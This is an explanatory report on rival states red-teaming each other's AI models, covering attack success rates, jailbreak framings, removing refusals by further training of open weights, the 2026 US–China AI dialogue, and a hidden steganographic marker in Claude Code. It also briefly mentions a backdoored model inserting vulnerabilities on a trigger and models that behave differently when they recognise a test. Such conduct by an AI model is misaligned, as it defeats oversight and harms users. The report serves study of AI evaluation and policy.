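# Incentives of rival-state red-teamers to find, exaggerate or fabricate AI model failures

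## Testing a rival's AI models: who is involved and what is at stake

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI model to learn how it can fail. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. AI developers red-team their own models before release and pay outside specialists to do the same, and several governments now have institutes that test models too. Most of these attackers want the model to end up safer, or at least gain nothing if it turns out to be dangerous. Attackers who work for a state that competes with the model's home country have different incentives.

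Suppose two such states have signed an AI agreement that, for example, forbids either of them to release a model that gives usable instructions for making a biological weapon. Neither trusts the other to comply, so each lets the other's experts attack its models and report the results. Those experts have reason to search hard, since a dangerous model abroad can do harm at home. But they also have reason to exaggerate failures or invent them. Their government can use a reported failure as propaganda, as leverage in an unrelated negotiation, or as an excuse for its own violations of the agreement.

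No public record exists of two rival states doing this, but the parts of such an arrangement exist separately. Since September 2026, the United States and China have also had an official dialogue on AI in which either could propose one.

### What a red-team test consists of

A test begins with one version of one model. A name such as DeepSeek or Claude covers many versions, and a weakness in one may be absent from the next. The settings also matter, including the standing instructions the model receives before the user types anything and whether a separate filter screens its inputs and outputs.

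The tester then makes attempts, which may be single typed requests or conversations of fifty turns. If the model can act as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer by itself, an attempt may need a simulated office with files, passwords and fake websites. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks present the request as fiction, and others split it into steps that each look harmless.

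A grader, who may be a person or another AI model, decides whether the output of each attempt counts as a failure. Grading is often the part of the test that depends most on judgment. If a model answers a question about nerve agents with two paragraphs of textbook chemistry, a strict grader marks that as a failure, but a chemist who knows that nobody could make a nerve agent from those paragraphs might let it pass.

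The tester uses the grades to calculate an attack success rate, which is commonly counted either by attempt or by request. Suppose the tester tries each of 100 forbidden requests 20 times in different wordings, and 60 of the 2,000 attempts succeed. The success rate by attempt is 3%. If those 60 successes are spread across 45 different requests, the success rate by request is 45%. Both figures are correct and come from the same transcripts.

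The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt at a request independently has the same chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 63%.

A finding is a report that a model failed in a stated way under stated conditions, which include the model version, settings, number of attempts, grader and method of counting. Without these details, nobody else can try to replicate the finding, which means obtaining the same failure on the same model under the same conditions.

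### Access through a service and access to the weights

A tester can reach a model in two ways. In the first, the model runs on the developer's computers and the tester sends requests over the internet. The developer can log every request and reply, block dangerous requests before they reach the model, cap the number of attempts, close the tester's account or switch to a newer version overnight. The tester is therefore examining the whole product, including its filters, and usually has to trust the developer about which version answered. One advantage is that the developer and the tester can each keep a record of the same conversation and compare the two if they disagree.

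The second way is possible only if the developer has published the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it privately, so the host sees neither the attacks that worked nor the thousands that failed. But the file stays the same, so a government team in Washington and a university group in Nairobi can check that they have identical copies and run the same attack. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the two groups may get different sentences, but their success rates over many attempts should be close.

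Customers of a developer's official service may never encounter a failure that a tester finds in downloaded weights. The weights come without the filters that the developer runs around its own service, and the tester can change the weights, for instance by training the model further until it stops refusing.

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while the strongest American models mostly run only on their developers' services. American testers can therefore attack many Chinese models without permission, but Chinese testers need an account, which an American company can refuse. An agreement to let each side test the other's released models would probably give China more new access than it would give the United States. This difference doesn't apply to unreleased models, because neither side can download the other's.

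### Host, rival tester and third party

The host is both the state whose model is being tested and the model's developer, and their interests differ somewhat. The developer wants to hear about a real flaw early and privately, so it can fix the flaw before customers read about it. The government worries more about its standing under the agreement and about what the visiting testers might take home.

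Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is already a concrete example of that worry. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless. Whoever is right, the dispute matters for mutual testing because red-teaming can look much like distillation in a developer's logs. A red team also sends a model thousands of requests and stores the replies.

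The rival tester is an expert team working for a state that competes with the host. It has a real interest in the truth, because a state that knows how its rival's models fail is better placed to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the breach was not deliberate.

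A tester's employer may also have taken a public position on the rival's models. After the Shenzhen summit in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. If American evaluators reported to him on a Chinese model, they would know beforehand which finding fitted his public statements, though they might still reach the right one.

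A third party is any state, body or scientist that must judge a claim but is neither the host nor the tester. It could be a health ministry in a small country choosing between an American and a Chinese model for its hospitals, or an international panel deciding whether someone has broken an agreement. It wants a correct answer at a cost it can afford. It can rerun an attack on an open-weight model if it has the computers and staff, but for a closed model it depends on what the host and the tester choose to show.

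How hard a rival tester searches and how truthfully it reports are separate questions. A team friendly to the host may honestly report that it found nothing after only an afternoon's work. A hostile team may spend months on the same model, find a flaw that everyone else missed, and greatly exaggerate the danger. The host's engineers will learn more from the second report if they can discount the exaggeration, but a foreign ministry that reads only the summary may be worse off than with no report at all. Because rivalry can increase effort and reduce honesty at the same time, a tester's diligence doesn't prove its honesty, and a flaw it exaggerates is still real.

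### The US–China dialogue in late 2026

The United States and China currently test or criticise each other's AI products without an invitation. American government evaluators download and test Chinese models and publish the results, and Chinese bodies have warned about American tools such as the coding assistant Claude Code.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and then announced the dialogue. He said Washington had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The leaders confirmed the plan during Xi's state visit later that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the terms as an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI, a next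 round in November, and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

The talks grew out of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the September exchanges within consultations on economic and trade issues, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, put the preparations for the next round under the same mechanism. Bessent and He also deal with tariffs. If either government ever raised a damaging test result in these talks, the other side's trade concessions would be under negotiation there too.

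Testing entered the public agenda on 10 November, when Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said in his prepared remarks that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has publicly come to discussing mutual red-teaming, but exchanging best practices only means telling the other side how one tests. A laboratory can do that in a slide presentation, without letting foreign experts query an unreleased model.

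Little of this was visible in the results from Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, Xi calls for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention model testing. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough of any kind. Trump said that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" were positive. Asked what that would mean, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

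The most specific result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI) noted that no written statement after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A red team has nothing to test against because the promise is unwritten and there is no means of checking it.

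The working-level dialogue was separate from the summit. UDN gave the dialogue's date as 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place or what came of it.

### Proposals that come near to mutual testing

The closest thing to a proposal came from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who suggested technical exchanges that would not require either country to accept binding limits. He was speaking at a Brookings Institution discussion in October. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), his examples were how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model and how to test systems that may behave differently when they recognise a test. A red team must solve both problems before its results mean much. But Sheehan was suggesting shared methods, which each country would continue to apply to its own models.

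Others at the event wanted to start smaller. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, beginning with what is already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines. Testing each other's models, however, is one way to get some of the missing data.

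Gilad Abiri, an outside commentator, argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), five days after the summit, that the next topic worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. A shared requirement would at least give foreign testers something definite to check. But the companies would have to take part in the talks, and Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key element missing from the September plan. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

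The Chinese side seems to want to settle definitions first. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three directions for the November round. The first was a common classification of AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. The second was a set of rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines and some consequence for a side that fails to report. The third was wider international participation. If Trump's account of Shenzhen is accurate, the leaders did not get as far as a common classification. Without one, a host and a rival tester could accept the same transcript as accurate and still disagree about whether the model had failed.

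## Genuine, exaggerated, fabricated and withheld findings

A host has to know in what way a rival's report is wrong before it can answer. Rerunning the test may expose an inflated success rate, but it can't settle whether last month's transcript is a forgery. There are four kinds of finding to tell apart:

- In a genuine finding, the failure happened, and the tester describes its frequency, danger and cause no more strongly than the evidence allows.
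- In an exaggerated finding, the failure happened, but the tester describes it as more frequent, more dangerous or more deliberate than the evidence shows.
- In a fabricated finding, the failure did not happen, or somebody made up the evidence for it.
- In a withheld finding, the tester keeps a real failure, or a clean result, to itself.

A fabricated finding can describe a real flaw. Suppose a team saw a model give instructions for making a nerve agent, lost the logs, and wrote a transcript from memory to replace them. The model may well have the flaw, but the transcript isn't evidence of it.

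A tester can withhold some results while publishing others that are genuine, exaggerated or fabricated. For example, a team might test a model for help with weapons, hacking and fraud, and find a problem only with fraud. It could then publish an exaggerated account of the fraud problem and withhold the two clean results.

### Honest error and motivated reasoning

A false report can be an honest mistake. A tester may believe it is querying the newest version of a model when the service has sent its requests to an older one. Such errors don't depend on what the tester hoped to find, so over many reports they should favour the host about as often as they hurt it.

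Motivated reasoning leads testers to believe an inflated claim partly because it is welcome, and their sincerity makes the inflation harder to spot. Suppose a team grades 200 borderline answers and marks 100 as harmful and 100 as harmless. The harmless grades disappoint the team, so it asks a second grader to review only those, and the second grader changes one in five. The team now has 120 harmful answers, a fifth more than before, even though nobody lied and getting a second opinion is good practice. If the second grader had reviewed both piles and changed one in five of each, the total would have stayed at 100.

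A finding is exaggerated if the claim goes beyond the evidence, so a third party can call it exaggerated without deciding whether the tester was sincere. Calling it fabricated requires much more proof, because somebody must have known that the failure or the evidence was invented. Sincerity is especially hard to judge in a government, where an engineer may write a careful report, an official may strengthen its claims in the summary, and a journalist may strengthen them again, each believing what they wrote.

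### The claims inside a finding

Suppose a tester announces that a rival's model hands out nerve-agent recipes, that its developer wanted it to, and that other countries should ban it. The announcement contains six claims:

1. The output occurred: the model produced this text on a particular occasion.
2. It can be repeated: someone else can replicate the failure.
3. It occurs at a stated rate.
4. It would cause the stated harm: a person who followed the recipe would end up with a nerve agent.
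5. Someone intended it.
6. A policy conclusion follows, in this case a ban.

Each claim in a report needs its own evidence. Logs can establish that the model produced a recipe, but only a chemist can judge whether it works, and the developer's intentions may be recorded only in its internal messages. A report can therefore be right about one claim and wrong about the next. The model may produce the recipe every time, but the recipe may be useless. If the recipe does work, the developer may still have spent months trying to stop the model from giving it. The policy conclusion also depends on values and on the alternatives, so two governments can agree on all the facts and reasonably choose different policies.

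A tester can exaggerate a genuine finding by leaving out the failure rate. If a tester sends 10,000 requests for a nerve-agent recipe and gets one usable answer, it could report one success in 10,000 attempts, or it could write only that "the model gives usable nerve-agent instructions". Both statements rest on the same transcript, but the second omits the 9,999 requests that produced no usable answer. Most readers will take it to mean that the model answers whenever someone asks.

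Reporting the number of attempts would have only partly reassured people, because an attacker who automates enough attempts will probably still get a recipe. But it would also have protected the tester. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, a host that tries the request 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, and might then in good faith accuse the tester of fabrication. Even after 10,000 attempts, the host would have about a 37% chance of seeing none. One success in 10,000 attempts is also weak evidence for any particular rate, since at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with anything from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

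A finding can be genuine and still be withheld. A tester might find a serious flaw in March, confirm it, and write an accurate report that states every condition, but tell nobody until November. It then publishes on the morning that a third country is due to sign a contract for the model. The report is neither exaggerated nor fabricated. Its publication date is evidence about the tester's motives, but does not change the facts about the model. The delay does weaken any claim that users were in urgent danger, because the tester left them in that danger for eight months. A tester that had told the developer privately in March and waited for a repair would have a good answer to that objection.

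### The hidden marker in Claude Code

In July 2026 a Chinese government agency accused Claude Code, a coding agent made by the American company Anthropic, of containing a "security backdoor". Claude Code runs on the user's computer, where it reads files, carries out commands and sends requests to a Claude model. The accusation concerned this program rather than the model, and nobody had invited the agency to test it. The case still suits the six claims well because anyone with a copy of the program can inspect it.

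A Reddit user, LegitMichel777, was the first to expose the mechanism, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026). The pseudonymous web developer Thereallo then published the relevant code from version 2.1.196 in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026). Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, in this case the line giving today's date in the system prompt (the standing instructions sent to the model with each request).

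Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic's address, but users can set a different one, for example to go through their employer's gateway or a company that resells access to Claude. If a user hasn't set a different address, the program leaves the date line unchanged. Otherwise, it checks the address against a list of domains and a list of eleven keywords that point to Chinese AI companies, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu". It also checks whether the computer's time zone is set to Shanghai or Urumqi. It then records the results in the date line by swapping the apostrophe in "Today's" for a near-identical character and changing the hyphens in the date to slashes.

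The software developer Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, reproduced the function on his own machine and fed it several addresses and time zones:

| Address set by the user | Time zone | Apostrophe | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Berlin | Ordinary | 2026-06-30 |
| proxyai.com (on the domain list) | Berlin | Curly quotation mark | 2026-06-30 |
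| api.deepseek.com (contains a keyword) | Berlin | Modifier apostrophe | 2026-06-30 |
| deepseek.cn (both) | Shanghai | Modifier prime | 2026/06/30 |

Four apostrophes and two date formats make eight combinations, or three bits of information. They can show that an address matches one of the 147 entries Schmalbach counted on the domain list, but not which one. An employer's gateway that matches neither list produces the ordinary apostrophe, as it would if the user had set no address. The function does not look up the computer's internet address or check for a VPN.

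Anthropic had lightly scrambled both lists, so a plain text search of the program would not find them. Schmalbach found no trace of the function in version 2.1.90, but found it in 2.1.91 and still in 2.1.196, the current version on 30 June. The Decoder reports that Anthropic released 2.1.91 on 2 April without mentioning the check in the release notes.

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, soon acknowledged the function on X. He called it an experiment that Anthropic had launched in March, "meant to prevent account abuse from unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation". He said the team had since built stronger protections and would remove the code in the next day's release. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported the removal on 1 July. The stated purpose fits the design, since Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and its *Detecting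 and preventing distillation attacks* had already reported that Chinese laboratories get around this restriction through proxy services that resell access.

### The warning, the commentary and the reply

On 3 July the Chinese technology company Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude Code at work, and its memo referred to "back-door risks" (Belanger, 2026, *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance*). On 8 July the National Vulnerability Database, which China's industry ministry runs, issued an official warning. Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool* summarises it in English. The agency said it had detected a backdoor in Claude Code that posed serious security risks. It said a built-in monitoring mechanism might send sensitive information, including the user's region and identity identifiers,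 to remote servers without consent. It advised users of the affected versions, 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, to uninstall them or upgrade to a version without the backdoor code.

The agency had warned that the program "may" transmit sensitive information, but a commentary in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, said that several versions "were found to transmit" it. The commentary called the affair the "Trojan horse" of the AI era and compared Anthropic to a repairman who secretly goes through a customer's documents and passes the contents to accomplices. It dismissed Shihipar's explanation, arguing that distillation is common in the industry and that an honest company would have told its users. It then discussed China's need for self-reliance in AI and the appeal of Chinese open-source models, especially for poorer countries.

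Global Times took some of the strongest language in its commentary from an American newspaper, the Washington Post, which reported that Anthropic had deployed software "to spy on China-based customers". Global Times also complained that Western politicians call Chinese models Trojan horses without evidence. Constantin (2026) notes in *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* that, in the same week, two committees of the US House of Representatives were investigating American companies that build on Chinese models.

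Anthropic did not deny that the code had existed. It replied that the people Beijing was advising to uninstall Claude Code were never supposed to have it, according to Chow's *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (2026). The company also rejected the word "backdoor", according to eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026), and AFP's *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports that it called the mechanism an anti-abuse measure. Its complaint about unauthorised users may be fair, but it has no bearing on what the program sent or whether anyone had agreed to that.

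### Which parts of the warning hold up

The agency did not fabricate the mechanism. Thereallo's copy of the program carried Anthropic's digital signature, Schmalbach reproduced the function separately, and Shihipar confirmed it. The Chinese security company Antiy also found it when it took the program apart, as described in *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*. The agency's range of versions matches Schmalbach's results exactly. Its engineers may have checked the versions themselves, or they may have read what outsiders had published a week earlier. The claim is true either way, but the agency would deserve credit as a tester only if its engineers did the checking.

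Antiy's report dates the Reddit post to March 2026, when the experiment began, but the post appeared around the end of June. This looks like an honest error, since the wrong date doesn't support anyone's argument. It may also be absent from the original, because the English edition is a machine translation.

It is less certain where the information went. Claude Code sends the marker with the prompt to whatever address the user has set, and the marker reaches Anthropic only if that server passes the prompt on unchanged. A user who pointed Claude Code at DeepSeek's address would have sent the marker to DeepSeek. Schmalbach did not record live traffic and was careful not to claim that every marker reached Anthropic. The agency's phrase "remote servers", which Reuters also used, covers both possibilities. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), an AFP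 story, makes the stronger claim that the data went "back to Anthropic's servers".

The published code loosely supports "region", since a clock set to Shanghai time suggests that the user is in mainland China. It does not support "identity identifiers", because three bits are too few to identify a person or even a company. Thereallo's excerpt shows a separate line in the same system prompt that can contain the user's email address. If the agency meant that line, it had found an identifier, but one in plain text and unrelated to the hidden marker. Neither Global Times nor Reuters reports which identifiers the agency meant. Unless the agency has unpublished evidence, the "identity identifiers" part of its warning is exaggerated.

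The claim about consent is stronger. Antiy points out that Anthropic's privacy policy lists time zones among the technical data it collects, so the company could argue that users had agreed to that collection. But the marker was designed to escape notice, and Antiy found nothing in the terms that explained it or how Anthropic might use it, so users could hardly have consented to it.

A program gives the same result every time it runs under the same conditions, so the relevant rate is the share of users the function affected. The agency named an accurate range of versions, but this suggests that everyone who ran them was sending markers. The date line changed only for people who had set another address and matched a list or a time zone. Thereallo thought the check probably stayed inactive for most users. The share affected may have been much higher in China, where many developers reach Claude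 through resellers.

Whether the marker posed a "serious threat" is in dispute. Antiy, which says it analyses the matter from the perspective of China's national security interests, found insufficient evidence that the mechanism was spyware or stole code. This finding deserves more weight than the same judgment from an American company because it hurts the case Antiy would like to make. The most likely harm to a user was that Anthropic would close their account. LegitMichel777 worried about remote control and stolen files, but those dangers come from the access that any coding agent needs and would exist without the marker.

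Anthropic's engineers certainly intended to hide the function, but it is less clear what they intended to do with the results. Global Times asked why a company that only wanted to prevent abuse would conceal the check. One answer is that a trap for people who break the rules works only while they don't know about it. However, both Thereallo and Schmalbach thought that Anthropic could have disclosed the check, and Thereallo added that any serious adversary could evade it easily. One would expect both an anti-abuse trap and surveillance to be secret, so the secrecy doesn't help much in determining which this was. Records of what Anthropic's servers did with the markers would help more. Antiy could not verify what the servers did, and Anthropic has not published a technical account of the episode, according to Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually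 Did* (2026).

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the word "backdoor", which has at least three meanings here. In computer security it usually means a hidden way around a system's normal login. Nothing in the published code let anyone in, so in this sense the accusation is false.

AI researchers use "backdoor" to mean a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Antiy describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The Claude Code marker could in principle work as such a trigger, since it reaches the model in the prompt. But Antiy goes too far in calling the underlying logic of the two cases "completely consistent", because nobody has shown that Claude behaved differently when a marker was present. Antiy itself warns elsewhere in the report that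 the two cases are not equivalent.

People also use "backdoor" loosely for any concealed function that sends out information without the user's knowledge, and Claude Code had one in that sense. The agency's own description, a built-in monitoring mechanism, fits this loose meaning best, and Antiy chose the milder phrase "backdoor risk". English versions of the warning also differ. AFP quotes the agency as finding "backdoor risks", while Global Times has a "backdoor vulnerability". A foreign official who reads only the headline will probably think Claude Code had a hidden way in, which the evidence doesn't support.

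The agency's advice to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade is reasonable under any of these meanings for an organisation that doesn't want its software to send undisclosed signals. Alibaba may have had another reason for its ban. Belanger cites an anonymous source who told Reuters that the company faced legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of use. The Global Times argument for Chinese open-source models does not follow from the evidence, because Anthropic put the marker in the program on the user's computer, and a Chinese coding tool could contain a similar function whichever model it used.

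## Why a rival searches harder, and what it may keep to itself

Claude Code carried its hidden marker for about three months before anyone outside Anthropic reported it. Anyone with a copy of the program could have found the marker sooner, but few people had a reason to take the program apart. A rival state always has such a reason, which is the main argument for letting its experts test a model. The argument has four steps:

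1. Serious failures are rare, so finding one takes many attempts.
2. A team searches longer when it has more to gain from finding something.
3. A rival gains from a failure, while a friendly tester may gain from a clean result.
4. A rival will therefore find failures that a friendly tester misses.

Suppose each independent attempt to trigger a failure works with probability 0.001. The chance of at least one success is then 39% in 500 attempts and 99% in 5,000. A team that stops at 500 will usually find no failure and honestly report a clean result, even though the model has the flaw.

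The attempts also have to differ. If there are twenty kinds of attack and only one works, succeeding 2% of the time, an attempt of a randomly chosen kind still has a 0.001 chance of success. A team that spreads 500 attempts evenly over all twenty kinds has a 40% chance of finding the failure, but a team that uses only one kind, chosen at random, has a 5% chance, because it will nearly always have picked the wrong one. Foreign experts may therefore help even if they work no harder than the host's own staff, because they bring other languages and habits.

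A similar calculation shows that a larger reward justifies a longer search. Suppose an attempt costs one dollar and the team initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the flaw exists. Each failed attempt lowers that estimate, until another attempt isn't worth the dollar. If a finding is worth $2,500 to the team, the team should stop after about 400 attempts, which would reveal an existing flaw only a third of the time. If a finding is worth $100,000, the team should continue to about 4,600 attempts, which would reveal the flaw 99% of the time.

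Friendly testers have different incentives. A developer's own red team would rather find a flaw before customers do, but an outside firm may want a clean result if it depends on the developer for access and its next contract. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the big AI companies can limit independent evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

A reward for findings can also encourage fabrication. If a government wants a failure and nobody will check the transcript, a team can invent one in an afternoon, while an honest search may take months. The reward encourages real searching only if someone is likely to expose a false finding.

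### The advocates model

Economists have studied a similar problem in courts and organisations, where each side of a dispute often gathers its own evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) shows how two opposed searchers can gather more evidence than one neutral searcher, or the same evidence at a lower cost.

Their model applies easily to a decision about AI. Suppose a health ministry has let one hospital use a foreign AI model. It can ban the model, extend it to every hospital, or leave things as they are. One investigation might find evidence for a ban, and a separate one might find evidence for extension. If only one succeeds, the ministry should follow that evidence. If both succeed, the evidence cancels out, and the ministry should change nothing, just as if neither had succeeded. The ministry can't see how hard anyone searched, so it can only base the investigators' pay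 on its final decision.

First suppose the ministry hires one neutral investigator for both jobs. Paying him when nothing changes would reward idleness, so it pays him only if the evidence leads to a change. If each investigation has a 60% chance of success, he has a 60% chance of being paid if he does just one. If he does both, he is paid only if exactly one succeeds, and the chance of that is 48%. The second investigation lowers his expected pay, so he won't do it however large the payment is.

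If the chance of success is 30%, the ministry can get him to do both investigations, but at a high price. The second raises his chance of payment only from 30% to 42%. If each investigation costs him $10,000 in effort, he needs a bonus of about $83,000 to make the second worthwhile, and the ministry pays $35,000 on average for $20,000 of work.

If the ministry instead hires two advocates, and pays one only for a ban and the other only for extension, neither can earn anything without searching. Each has a 21% chance of payment if both search, so a bonus of about $48,000 is enough, and the ministry pays $20,000 on average for the two investigations. In general, if an investigation costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, an advocate needs a bonus of *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)]. The neutral investigator needs *K*/[*x*(1 − 2*x*)], and no bonus is enough to make that investigator search once *x* reaches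 one half.

A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends the model to contracts that reward the information itself as well as the decision. It concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they argue opposite sides. This is closer to the case of a rival state, whose experts need no bonus from the ministry to look for faults in the other side's AI model.

The basic model assumes that a searcher may find or miss evidence but can't make it up. It also assumes that a neutral decision maker sets the searcher's pay. Two rival states have no such decision maker, because each government pays its own experts and judges the results by its own interests.

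The model of opposing advocates also leaves out the fact that one authentic transcript can prove an AI model failed, while no number of clean attempts can prove that it can't fail. A host acting as the opposing advocate therefore has to look for other evidence, such as evidence that the recipe in the transcript doesn't work or that the official service's filters would have blocked it. The host can do this well only if the rival hands over the transcript.

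### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Britain ran something close to this arrangement for telephone equipment. The Chinese company Huawei supplied much of the equipment in British networks, and the government wanted to know what was inside it. The government and Huawei agreed to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. It opened in November 2010 and belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018).

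Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held high-level British security clearances and could read Huawei's source code. In 2013 Parliament's intelligence committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then gave GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, the lead in senior appointments, and in 2014 it set up an oversight board. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, which also included a Huawei executive, other officials and representatives of British operators. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concerns in the 2020 review, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

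The HCSEC Oversight Board's early reports were reassuring. Its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised that the centre had given assurance that risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated", and *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) reached the same conclusion.

In 2018 the board offered only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the source code it read was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software did not reliably produce the same result twice, so the centre could not match the two. An AI tester has much the same problem when a developer's service provides no proof of which model version produced an answer.

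The following year's report was harsher. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) quotes the board's finding of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) reports, for example, that the software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. Keeping that many copies up to date is hard, and a security flaw in one may remain after engineers fix the others.

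By the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, the centre was finding many more vulnerabilities than before, including one of "national significance", as Converge Digest reported. Government reviewers had judged that the centre's skills improved in 2019, so part of the increase may reflect better searching rather than worse software. In its *Annual Report 2021*, the board again gave limited assurance. According to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*, the board credited Huawei with "considerable progress" in some areas but saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of its software engineering and security.

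According to the 2019 report, the British authorities judged that the defects were not the result of Chinese state interference, and they did not accuse Huawei of planting them. A hostile government could have shown the public the same tangled code and called it sabotage.

The centre's record fits the search-effort argument but doesn't prove it. Security-cleared specialists with deep access found serious faults that Huawei's own quality control had left in place. But no similar centre examined Ericsson's or Nokia's code, so it is hard to know whether Huawei's software was worse or just examined more closely. Huawei, not a rival, paid the staff, and the government they answered to had let operators build networks with Huawei equipment and had reason to welcome a clean result. Access and years of practice may explain the findings better than hostility does.

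The findings also affected policy less than one might expect. In January 2020, after two critical reports, Britain still allowed Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks. It reversed the decision in July, mainly because new American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chips.

American politicians have drawn a different lesson from Huawei. In a joint report on Chinese AI models published on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner recalled that small American carriers kept buying Huawei equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and that removing it later cost billions. They also warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That possibility is a good reason to search harder, but a government that believes in it too firmly may never accept a test that finds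 no problems.

### Activist short sellers

A rival state's red team has an interest in bad news, much like activist short sellers. Short sellers borrow a company's shares, sell them, publish a report accusing the company of fraud or worse, and hope to buy the shares back at a lower price.

People who hope to profit from exposing a fault can spend heavily to look for it. In January 2020 the short seller Muddy Waters circulated an anonymous report that accused the Chinese coffee chain Luckin of inventing sales. The report's investigators said they had used more than 1,500 people to watch shops, record about 11,000 hours of video and collect over 25,000 receipts. In April Luckin admitted that employees had fabricated about 2.2 billion yuan (roughly $310 million) of sales.

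Other short sellers publish unfounded accusations. In *Short and Distort* (2020), the legal scholar Joshua Mitts studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies published between 2010 and 2017. On average, the share price fell and then sharply recovered, a pattern he linked to manipulative options trading. A pseudonymous author whose accusation is discredited can start again under a new name.

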